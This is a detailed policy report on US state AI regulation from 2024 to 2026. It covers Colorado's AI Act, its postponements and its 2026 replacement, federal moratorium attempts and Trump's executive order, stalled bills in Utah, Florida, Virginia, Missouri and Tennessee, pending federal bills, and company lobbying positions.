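State Senators James Maroney of Connecticut and Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader in Colorado, worked together on identical bills. They wanted a framework that other states or the federal government could use, according to *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), from the Colorado business news site The Sum & Substance. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the Colorado bill originated in model legislation written by a company that sells human resources software. Workday, which sells such software, said it had worked with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. It praised the Colorado law and hoped other states would align with it.

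The Colorado bill, SB 24-205, targeted algorithmic discrimination, the unfair treatment of people because of race, disability or another protected trait, whether or not anyone intended it. It applied to "high-risk" systems, which help make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or medical care. The duties fell on two kinds of business:

- **Developers**, which make or sell the systems, had to use reasonable care to avoid discrimination and tell customers how they had trained the system. They also had to publish a summary of how they managed risks, and inform the attorney general if they discovered a significant risk of discrimination.
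- **Deployers**, which use the systems, had to run a risk management program, check each year for discrimination, tell people when AI was involved in a decision, and let them appeal.

A landlord who bought tenant-screening software, for example, would have had to check it for bias every year and give rejected applicants a way to challenge the result.

### Colorado goes first

The Connecticut Senate passed Maroney's bill, SB 2, in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that it fell short in the House after Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, threatened to veto it. Lamont made the threat as the Colorado bill neared its final votes, so Rodriguez had to choose between dropping the bill and making Colorado the only state with such a law. Governor Jared Polis's administration wanted Rodriguez to turn the bill into a task force instead.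 Rodriguez refused, and the bill passed the Senate 28 to 7 and the House 41 to 22.

Several business groups asked Governor Polis to reject Colorado's AI Act, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which wanted "a thorough review" of risks and rewards before any law. Polis signed it on May 17, 2024, "with reservations". He wrote to legislators that protecting consumers from AI discrimination was "better considered and applied by the federal government", which could preempt state laws that impose varied burdens. R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* said the letter read more like a veto notice.

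Polis preferred federal action but signed the state law. It would not take effect until February 1, 2026, which he told reporters left "ample time" for improvements. If the federal government did not preempt the states by then, he wanted the legislature to amend the law.

On June 13, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser published a letter promising to revise the law before it took effect (State of Colorado (2024)). They hoped Colorado's action would signal to federal policymakers that states wanted a national framework. They also promised to keep the law consistent with coming rules in other states and said they "remain open to delays" for that purpose. But the changes they listed were mostly about cost. They wanted a narrower definition of AI, fewer duties for small companies that use other firms' software, and investigations after the fact instead of advance disclosure. A federal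 law with the original requirements would not have addressed those concerns.

### The Virginia veto

Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, in February 2025. It would have set requirements for developing and using high-risk systems, with civil penalties that the attorney general would enforce. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March.

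In his veto message, quoted by the law firm Reed Smith, Youngkin wrote that government should help innovators and not place "onerous burdens on our Commonwealth's many business owners". He predicted that Virginia would lose jobs, investment and access to new technology under the bill. He also supported some governance of AI and pointed to safeguards that Virginia's executive branch had already adopted.

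One way to test whether a governor is deferring to Congress is to ask whether his objection would disappear if Congress passed the same rule. Youngkin's would not, because a federal version of HB 2094 would burden the same businesses in the same way. Polis's complaint about a patchwork of state laws would disappear, but his complaint about a "complex compliance regime" would remain. Youngkin therefore opposed the rule itself, while Polis objected to Colorado's rule and also preferred federal law.

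### The 2025 attempts to amend Colorado's law

Lobbyists in Colorado soon cited the defeats in other states. Brittany Morris Saunders, president of the Colorado Technology Association, told a state Senate committee in May 2025 that Colorado was still the only state with such a law, and that similar bills elsewhere had stalled or been vetoed (The Colorado Sun, 2025).

The committee was considering SB 25-318, which Rodriguez had introduced about a week earlier to answer the industry's complaints. The bill would have removed the duty of reasonable care, according to *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025), by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. It would also have exempted more small companies and delayed the act's most demanding parts until 2027.

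The Colorado Technology Association opposed the bill even though it eased the law. When Rodriguez asked Saunders whether it was at least an improvement, she answered that her board would have asked for amendments if it had thought so. Saunders wanted the start date moved to the end of 2026. Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, a labor federation that was neutral on the bill, complained that the industry had received "90% of what they wanted" and was still divided. The Colorado Bankers Association objected because it feared that banks would have to notify customers each time they blocked a card payment on suspicion of fraud.

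Weiser also asked for a one-year delay to allow time to repair the law. His office had worried in 2024 that the bill had too few guardrails, but he now thought that requiring every deployer to assess its systems would be costly for deployers and very hard for his staff to enforce. He did not expect Congress to act during the delay. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (Weiser, 2025), he wrote that national leadership would be ideal but that Congress had "demonstrated an inability to lead" on technology, and he called state action a "second best strategy".

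Rodriguez had planned to offer a much shorter delay, to April 14, 2026. When the association kept objecting, he asked the committee to shelve his bill, and it voted 5 to 2 to do so. A Republican amendment to delay the law until January 2027 had just failed, 3 to 4, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25-318* (2025).

Later that day, Polis, Weiser, the mayor of Denver and three members of Congress still urged legislators to delay the law until January 2027. They wrote that the pause would let consumer advocates, businesses and "other states" work out a balanced framework.

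The following night Representative William Lindstedt tried to attach the delay to an unrelated bill about criminal evidence. The bill needed preliminary approval by midnight. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law, offered amendments and talked until the deadline passed, according to The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline* (2025). Titone argued that companies had already had plenty of time and that if the state kept giving them more, "they're going to try to repeal the law".

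Polis also wanted federal action that spring. His office told the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, that he supported preempting state law "for several years to give Congress time to figure this out" (Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado’s restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*). Such a moratorium would have stopped Colorado's law as well as those of other states.

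### A special session and a new date

Polis called a special session for August 21, 2025, to deal with an $800 million budget shortfall and the AI law. The mayors of the state's three largest cities wrote that Colorado could not afford to let the law take effect "in its current form", Colorado Politics (2025) reported. *Please Pause and Improve Colorado’s AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025), a letter published by the think tank TechFreedom, asked legislators to pause the law and make "targeted improvements".

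Rodriguez and Titone nearly reached a deal to rewrite the act, but it collapsed over how far developers should be liable when a customer's use of their system discriminates against someone. Rodriguez withdrew the liability amendment too late to save the deal. "Business, consumer protection advocates, labor and educators came together", he said, but large technology companies would not accept the liability (Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*). On August 25 he gave up on a compromise.

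After an attempt to rewrite Colorado's 2024 AI law failed, the legislature passed SB 25B-004, which moved the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, but left its requirements unchanged. Some accounts, including CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), from a project that tracks state AI bills, wrongly describe the bill as a transparency law with duties of its own.

### Repeal and replacement

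In October 2025 Polis convened a work group that included consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, venture capitalists and technology companies of all sizes. On March 17, 2026, the group unanimously proposed a narrower law to replace the 2024 act. *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, attributes the effort partly to pressure from the Trump administration.

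Federal pressure increased in April, when Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, arguing that it was too vague and violated the First Amendment. The U.S. Department of Justice joined the suit and argued that requiring companies to reduce algorithmic discrimination was unconstitutional, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide. The federal government was trying to strike down Colorado's rule without offering one of its own. Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to pause the case while the legislature worked, and a magistrate judge agreed. The work group had already agreed on its proposal, so the suit can't explain the rewrite, but it gave legislators another reason to hurry.

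Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). At its first hearing, the state's ACLU and the Colorado Technology Association supported it, and nobody testified against it. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Reports and several others wanted amendments (Colorado General Assembly, *Bill Summary For SB26-189*, 2026).

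### The law that now applies

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the entire 2024 act, whose duties never applied to anyone. Most of the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers decisions made on or after that date. A few sections, mainly those requiring the attorney general to write rules, took effect when Governor Polis signed the bill.

| | 2024 act (SB 24-205) | 2026 act (SB 26-189) |
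|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a substantial factor in an important decision | Automated technology that "materially influences" one |
| Duty of reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | Dropped |
| Risk management programs and impact assessments | Yes | Dropped |
| Reports to the attorney general about discrimination risks | Yes | Dropped |
| Information from developers to deployers | Yes | Yes, including intended uses, kinds of training data and known limits |
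| Notice to the person affected | Yes | Yes, with an explanation within 30 days of a bad outcome |
| Challenging a decision | Appeal | Correction of wrong data, and human review where "commercially reasonable" |
| Legal services | Covered | Not covered |
| Time to fix a violation before a penalty | Not guaranteed | 60 days until 2030 if a fix is possible, except for knowing or repeated violations |

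Under the new law, a person turned down for an apartment can learn that software scored the application, ask which system it was, correct an error in the data, and request a review. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision and must not simply accept the software's result. But the law does not require anyone to check for bias in advance. Discrimination is still illegal, and rejected applicants can still sue under older laws, although they can rarely see how the software treated everyone else. The annual checks in the 2024 act were a way to find patterns of bias across applicants.

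The new text also settles disputes that had blocked earlier deals. In a discrimination case, courts must divide fault between developer and deployer, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had intended or marketed. Neither side can use a contract to shift its share of the fault to the other. The law exempts fraud prevention, which addresses the bankers' complaint.

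The law also defers to federal law in a few places. A lender can use the notice that federal credit law already requires if it also meets the state's standard. The law does not cover medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees. These provisions resemble a federal-equivalence clause, but they refer to federal rules that already exist.

Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's act. The legislature gave the office $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

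### The attorney general's rules

Colorado Attorney General Weiser's office must adopt rules by January 1, 2027, on what companies disclose after an adverse decision and how people can correct data or get a review. It filed a draft on August 11, 2026, and scheduled a hearing for October 26, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The rulemaking also covers a separate new law on chatbots.

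The draft goes further than business groups expected. Under a revised version from October, the office would presume that software materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker looked at it, and the decision matched it. A company could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that its reviewer had independently studied substantial information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". The objection is fair, because a good reviewer and an accurate tool will often agree. But the company holds the evidence of how it made a decision, and without some presumption the state would struggle to prove influence at all.

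The Chamber also wanted the duties to begin at least twelve months after the final rules, or to be phased in. Weiser's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Technology and banking groups made similar complaints, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

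As of November 20, Colorado's law was still set to take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). California's rules on automated decisions take effect the same day, although the two states have very different thresholds for which businesses they cover. But Colorado may not be able to penalize anyone for some time. Once Colorado's rules are final, xAI has 28 days to ask the court for an injunction. The state cannot investigate or penalize violations that occur up to the 14th day after the judge's decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Chambers reports that this agreement also covers the 2026 law.

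Connecticut passed its CART Act two years after Governor Lamont stopped the bill matching Colorado's in 2024, and its requirements took effect sooner than Colorado's, on October 1, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Employers that send the layoff notices required by the federal WARN Act must now disclose whether AI was involved. Like most of Colorado's new law, this is a disclosure requirement, which is much less work for an employer than checking its software for discrimination every year. The Colorado press accounts of Lamont's 2024 threat give no reason for it, so they don't show whether he was waiting for Congress.

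### Waiting for Congress or buying time to bargain

In Colorado, the requests for delay came from the law's own sponsor as well as its opponents, and they differed in length and purpose.

| Who asked | When | Delay until | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Rodriguez | May 2025 | April 14, 2026 | Finish amending the law |
| Colorado Technology Association | May 2025 | End of 2026 | More time to prepare, since no other state had followed |
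| Attorney General Weiser | May 2025 | One year later than planned | Repair the law |
| Polis, Weiser and four other officials | May 2025 | January 2027 | Negotiate a new framework |
| Polis's office | 2025 | Several years, in every state | Give Congress time |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | October 2026 | Twelve months after the final rules | Prepare to comply |

In Colorado, the only request to wait for Congress was Governor Polis's support for a federal moratorium. The state's postponements were meant to give legislators time to rewrite the law. The 2026 session was due to end on May 13, so a start date of June 30 gave them one more regular session. Nobody tied the date to a bill in Congress. Colorado could have adjusted to a federal law if Congress had passed one in the meantime, but it spent the time on its own work group and bill.

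Postponement can amount to deferral even if no one intends it. While the negotiations went on, Colorado had the same regulatory gap as if it had been waiting for federal action.

Delay also changed the bargaining. A company that expects a law to be weakened has good reason to prefer delay to compromise, and the Colorado Technology Association asked for a later effective date while opposing a bill that would have eased its members' duties. Titone correctly predicted that more time would lead to repeal. But consumer groups helped write the replacement and Titone is among its sponsors, so the result was not simply a victory for industry. Far more legislators voted for the replacement than for the 2024 act.

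If Weiser's office publishes its rules in December and grants the Chamber's request, companies will not have to comply until December 2027, 22 months after the date legislators chose in 2024.

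## Federal attempts to block state AI laws, and the states that held back

Legislators who left smoking or privacy to Congress were guessing that a federal law might come. With AI, federal officials began explicitly asking states in 2025 to hold off, before they had a federal rule to offer. Congress twice refused to ban state AI laws. President Trump then signed an executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money. In 2026, AI bills stalled in Utah, Florida, Virginia and Missouri, where lawmakers cited the order or the White House's objections.

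### Two defeats in Congress

The House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws in May 2025, by 215 votes to 214, as part of a large budget bill. Such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Senate's Byrd rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the Senate Commerce Committee tried to get around the rule by requiring states to comply with the moratorium if they wanted grants from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

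The administration tried again in November. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted the annual defense bill to preempt some state AI laws. They hoped to head off rules in New York and California. Congress left the provision out of the bill, which did give state police new powers over dangerous drones.

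### The executive order of December 11, 2025

An executive order tells federal agencies what to do. It cannot cancel a state law, because preemption requires an act of Congress or a valid regulation under one. Trump's order instead gave agencies three ways to put pressure on states:

- The attorney general had to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome".
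- The Commerce Department had to draw up a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days.
- The Commerce Department also had to cut off some BEAD money to states with such laws, as far as federal law allowed. The order put other federal grants at risk too.

The White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

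The order revived the broadband condition that senators had removed five months earlier, but this time it applied only to "non-deployment" funds, the money left over once a state has paid for its internet connections. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who helped draft the 2021 broadband law, called the threat a "gross overreach of federal power" in Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026).

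The Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). The order named only Colorado's law, so most legislators had to guess in their 2026 sessions which bills would count as onerous. That uncertainty probably deterred more bills than a short published list would have. By mid-June the Associated Press had found no sign of the administration withholding money or suing a state under the order, although the Justice Department had joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April.

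Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that in early March the White House wanted states to back off in almost all cases until a federal framework passed. On March 20 the White House recommended that Congress preempt state laws that went beyond a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and that it legislate on children, intellectual property and free speech. By then Utah's session was over and Florida's had reached its scheduled end.

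### Utah

Utah's HB 286, by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, was a version of California's SB 53 with child protection added. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. If the developer also ran a chatbot that had a million monthly users and was likely to attract children, it would have needed a child protection plan. Fines would have been up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

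The bill defined a reportable incident more broadly than SB 53 does. It included losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, as long as the incident showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", so it might have required OpenAI to report the July break-in at Hugging Face.

A House committee approved the bill unanimously in late January. White House officials then spoke to Fiefia several times over about two weeks and urged him not to move it forward, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A source told Axios that the officials had offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable. On February 12 the White House sent the state Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the legislation "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" and gave no legal reason.

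Accounts of the timing differ. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reported that the bill had been stuck in the House since the beginning of February, about when the calls started. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reported that, days after the memo, the House majority leader moved to "circle" the bill, which sets it aside on the floor. The bill never got a final vote.

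Utah's leaders gave national security as their reason. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised it but did not explain how it applied. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concerns about state law "telling the federal government around what to do on national security" (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). The bill's text gives that concern little support. It put no duties on the federal government, excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, let companies redact published documents to protect national security, and included a federal-equivalence clause for incident reports.

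Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, said publicly that AI regulation should be left to the states. Schultz promised further study of HB 286 and said the House would "for sure" advance another of Fiefia's bills, on companion chatbots, which are designed to act like friends or partners. The House passed that bill, which required hourly reminders to minors that they were not talking to a person. Utah's Republican leaders were willing to let Washington regulate how companies develop AI, but not how people use it.

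Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, told Axios that the "mid-session attack memo" had caused enough confusion to kill HB 286. The 45-day session also left little time to recover. On March 3, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They pointed out that the order had exceptions.

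### Florida

Governor Ron DeSantis strongly supported Florida's SB 482, the "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights". It would have barred companion chatbots from talking to minors without a parent's consent and required them to remind users that they weren't human. It also covered the use of people's likenesses and AI in political advertisements. Companies that didn't fix a violation within 45 days would have faced fines of $50,000, according to Caputo (2026), in *DeSantis’ AI Bill of Rights clears Senate*.

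The Florida Senate passed the "AI Bill of Rights" by 35 votes to 2 on March 4. Its sponsor, Tom Leek, had said at a February hearing, "If your plan is to wait for Congress, God help you." WUSF's *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026) reported that the House version never got a hearing in any of its four assigned committees. House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Republican, told reporters, "We do believe that the federal government should take care of AI". He had also expressed "massive concerns with the state's ability to deal with anything in tech", according to Local 10's *AI bill on child safety stalls in Florida House* (2026).

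The White House contacted Perez and his staff in February about opposing the bill, sources told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. But the House bill had been sitting in its first subcommittee since mid-January, and according to *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026), Perez had been leaving AI to the federal government for two years. The White House therefore probably reinforced a decision he had already made.

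Perez may have had other reasons. The House under his leadership opposed most of DeSantis's ideas, and relations between the two chambers were so bad that the budget was stalled. When DeSantis put AI on the agenda of a special session in late April, the Senate passed the bill again. Perez refused again, this time giving the procedural reason that nobody had filed an AI bill before the session began (Mitchell, 2026, *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*).

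Perez's statements are still the clearest example of deferral on a state AI bill. He had the power to stop the bill, and he said on the record that he was leaving the subject to Washington. He deferred even on child protection, which the White House had said it would leave alone.

The policy ended with his speakership. On November 17 his Republican successor, Sam Garrison, urged action on AI in his first speech as speaker. He warned of systems that improve themselves until people can no longer understand or control them, and he set up a committee on advanced technology, according to Focal News' *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings* (2026).

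### Virginia, Missouri and Tennessee

The threat to broadband money had its best-documented effect in Virginia. Delegate Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chairs the House of Delegates' technology committee, announced that AI bills could not conflict with the state's consumer data law, cost money that the budget didn't provide, or put the BEAD broadband money at risk. He told Radio IQ that he had turned one of his own bills, which would have certified trusted AI providers, into a study because of the order (*Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia*, 2026).

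His committee postponed several other bills to 2027. Two would have restricted chatbots that talk to vulnerable people or children, one by Democratic Delegate Michelle Maldonado and one by Republican Senator Tara Durant. A third, by Democratic Senator Saddam Salim, would have stopped health insurers from relying on AI alone to decide claims.

Maldonado first thought her bill was safe because the order made an exception for child safety. She began to doubt that exception after the White House sent Utah a memo opposing a bill that also dealt with child safety, according to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026).

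In February, Hayes said over $800 million was at risk, and in May he said $1.48 billion. The larger figure is roughly Virginia's entire BEAD allocation, but the order threatened only the money left over after construction. His other reasons, he told VPM News, were that many of the bills were premature and not "sound structurally in terms of technology", and that it was not always best for a state to go first.

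Just after the committee shelved his bill, Salim told VPM News that concerns about the threat were "real". Weeks later he told Cardinal News that legislators were using the order as a "smoke screen" for moving slowly, that he doubted his bill would have affected the funds, and that the state could have sued if it had. Both accounts may be true, since nobody had yet carried out the threat, and it could have worried some members while giving others an excuse to delay.

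In Missouri, Republican Senator Joe Nicola proposed a bill making owners and operators responsible for harm caused by their AI systems. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, two fellow Republicans stalled it on the floor over nearly $90 million in broadband funds. Nicola then called the White House, where an official told him that the bill was too broad and some penalties too steep. By April he was on his eleventh draft. Nicola said he would rather Congress dealt with AI but would act because it had not.

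Tennessee's legislature narrowed an AI bill instead of stopping it. The bill, from Republican Senator Ken Yager, originally barred AI developers and chatbot companies from making misleading statements about major safety risks. On April 7 Yager told the state Senate that the White House had called that morning, and he offered an amendment "at the suggestion of the White House" that cut parts of the bill to focus on child safety and reporting.

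### The states that went ahead

Illinois faced the same order and passed its frontier law almost unanimously. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the threat, telling the Associated Press that Illinois was "pretty independent". New York's governor signed the rewritten RAISE Act in March, and Connecticut passed its CART Act. Colorado replaced its AI act with a narrower one.

Republicans also kept working on AI bills. Representative Thad Claggett of Ohio, who signed the letter to Trump, told Axios that he was still revising a bill to deny AI systems legal personhood and would contact the White House only when the bill was ready.

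Party control does not easily explain the difference between Illinois and Virginia, since Democrats control the legislature in both. Nor does money alone. Brennen, who also made the half-year count of AI laws, found that the broadband funds at stake did not explain which states held back. In Virginia, one committee chair could apply his own test to every AI bill that came before him. Florida's bill also depended on one person, the speaker. A threat from Washington has more effect where a single official controls which bills get a vote and either takes the threat seriously or already agrees with it.

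### What the yearly counts can show

MultiState's annual totals rose from 634 state AI bills and 99 laws in 2024 to 1,208 bills and 144 laws in 2025. Those totals end in 2025, so the comparison with 2026 relies on Brennen's counts through July 1 of each year, which fell from 121 laws in 39 states to 109 laws in 29 states.

MultiState's figures vary with the date and method of the count. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) uses an earlier MultiState tally for 2025, with 1,136 bills and 136 laws. Brennen's figure covers only half the year, so subtracting it from MultiState's annual total would be a mistake.

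The federal threats did not stop legislators from introducing bills. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press in June that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. But the number of laws passed by midyear fell by 10 percent, and the number of states passing them fell by about a quarter. States that did pass laws averaged 3.8 each, up from 3.1. These figures are consistent with the threats deterring some states but not others.

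Much of the drop may have other causes. Four legislatures meet only in odd-numbered years, which could account for up to four of the ten states that dropped out of the count, and some of the others had not finished their sessions.

The count also gives every law the same weight. Virginia passed a few AI measures in 2026, including one to create a safety advisory board, so it can count as an active state even though it postponed its chatbot and insurance bills. Tennessee's bill, if it became law, would count once whether or not the White House had cut it down. Since few AI laws regulate AI companies directly, a federal threat could remove most of the regulation a state had planned while barely changing its total.

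Hayden's memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies responds to Sacks, who had defended the March framework by pointing to 1,200 state AI bills and "fifty different directions". Hayden examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33, in 12 states, put requirements on developers or the companies using AI. The number of bills introduced is therefore a poor measure of the rules that companies face.

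Counts also cannot show why a bill died. Hayes's public test, Perez's remarks and the recorded objections in Missouri are stronger evidence of the threat's effect than any count, but they cover only a few states. There is no comparable record of the legislators who decided not to file a bill.

### The federal bills and drafts in December 2026

The first bipartisan House proposal to combine federal AI safety rules with limits on state law came on June 4, 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support preemption, according to the Institute for Law & AI. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the cyber abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had prompted her to act.

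Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. The draft would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

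Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered federal safety requirements in return for preemption. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. His group had just started an advertising campaign against preemption in Trahan's state. Under the draft, a state that found a gap in its own law, as California did that summer, could not have closed it for three years.

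The sponsors gave way on part of this when they introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The bill displaced state law only on the catastrophic risks it covered. States kept their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill still set uniform national standards for audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It therefore limited what California's SB 53 and the laws copied from it could require.

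*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act again. Transformer reported in December, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that the new version would not override stronger state laws. Neither would Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model, or the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

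| Bill or draft | Effect on state law | Floor or ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Freezes state laws on AI development for three years | Temporary ceiling |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Displaces state rules on the catastrophic risks it covers | Ceiling on that subject |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Floor |
| MONITOR Act | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Floor |
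| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Floor |
| Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft (spring) | Lets states give children and consumers stronger protection | Floor on those subjects |
| SECURE Data Act | Displaces state laws that relate to its provisions | Ceiling |

The SECURE Data Act is mainly a privacy bill, but it would also require companies to disclose their use of AI in important decisions about people, according to Cardinal News. It could therefore displace some of the notices that Colorado will require from January, depending on how courts read "relates to".

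In eighteen months the leading proposals in Congress moved from a ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to federal rules that states could exceed. A legislature that shelved a frontier AI bill in early 2026 to avoid a conflict with federal law would have faced little risk of one under the versions pending in December. None of these proposals is law, and they expire with the current Congress in January 2027. The bills that Virginia postponed return that same year.

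## Company positions compared: opposition, neutrality and support

In several of these cases, companies asked state lawmakers to leave a subject to the federal government. They usually also gave other reasons, and some later asked states for rules.

| Case | Main companies' position | Reason they gave | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle exhaust, 1960s | Carmakers opposed California's limits, then asked for national ones | California was a special case; later, other states were about to follow | Federal standards, with a waiver for California |
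| Self-driving cars, 2026 | Robotaxi companies backed state laws that let them operate, and a federal law to override the rest | One set of rules for the country | No federal law; service where states allow it |
| Drones, California SB 142, 2015 | Opposed | The FAA should regulate drones | Vetoed, but not in deference to the FAA |
| Internet providers' privacy, California AB 375, 2017 | Opposed | Vague rules from a single state | Stalled, then became a general privacy law |
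| General privacy laws, since 2021 | Backed the Virginia model, fought stronger bills | Differences between states raise costs | More than twenty states adopted the model |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI opposed; Google opposed unless amended; Anthropic leaned in favor after amendments | OpenAI: frontier models are a federal matter | Vetoed, by a governor who defended a state role |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Trade groups opposed | Vague terms; a federal approach would be better | Signed, then rewritten to match California's law |
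| Colorado AI Act, 2024–2026 | The state technology association asked for delay, then backed the replacement | No other state had such a law | Postponed, then replaced with a narrower law |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic supported; a startup coalition objected to audits | OpenAI: a step toward a nationwide approach | Enacted |

This comparison omits tobacco companies because the smoking study counted health lobbyists instead. It also omits Utah and Florida because the documented pressure there came mainly from the White House.

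Most of the bills that companies fought died or came back weaker, but company opposition may not be the only reason. The two governors who vetoed bills did not adopt the argument for federal action, and Colorado's governor and attorney general had their own doubts about the law that the technology association wanted to postpone.

### How a position gets on the record

Some states require organizations that lobby on a bill to report whether they support it, oppose it or are neutral. In others, the only record is a committee's minutes or its list of witnesses. In *CHORUS*, Hall, Basseches and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of record to collect over 13 million positions on bills in 17 states between 1997 and 2022. Eight states supplied lobbying reports and eleven supplied records of testimony (Colorado and Montana supplied both).

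The dataset covers 17 states but not California, New York, Virginia or Utah, so it can't show what companies did on the best-known AI bills. The evidence on those bills comes from letters, press reports and legislative analyses.

Company positions are harder to study in Congress than in these states because the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act requires organizations to list the issues they lobby on, but not which side they take. A company could tell a state legislature that it wants a federal law, then lobby against every version of one without having to disclose its opposition in its federal reports.

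### What neutrality can mean

A company is neutral when it declares that it neither supports nor opposes a bill. Pooled across states, about 52 percent of the private lobbying positions in CHORUS are neutral, compared with fewer than 3 percent of the positions in public testimony.

Private citizens explain part of the gap, because they make up a large share of the witnesses and few of them testify without taking a side. But the gap also appears within the two states that have both lobbying and testimony records. In Colorado, 57.5 percent of lobbying positions are neutral, compared with 7.3 percent of positions in testimony. In Montana, the figures are 32.8 and 9.3 percent.

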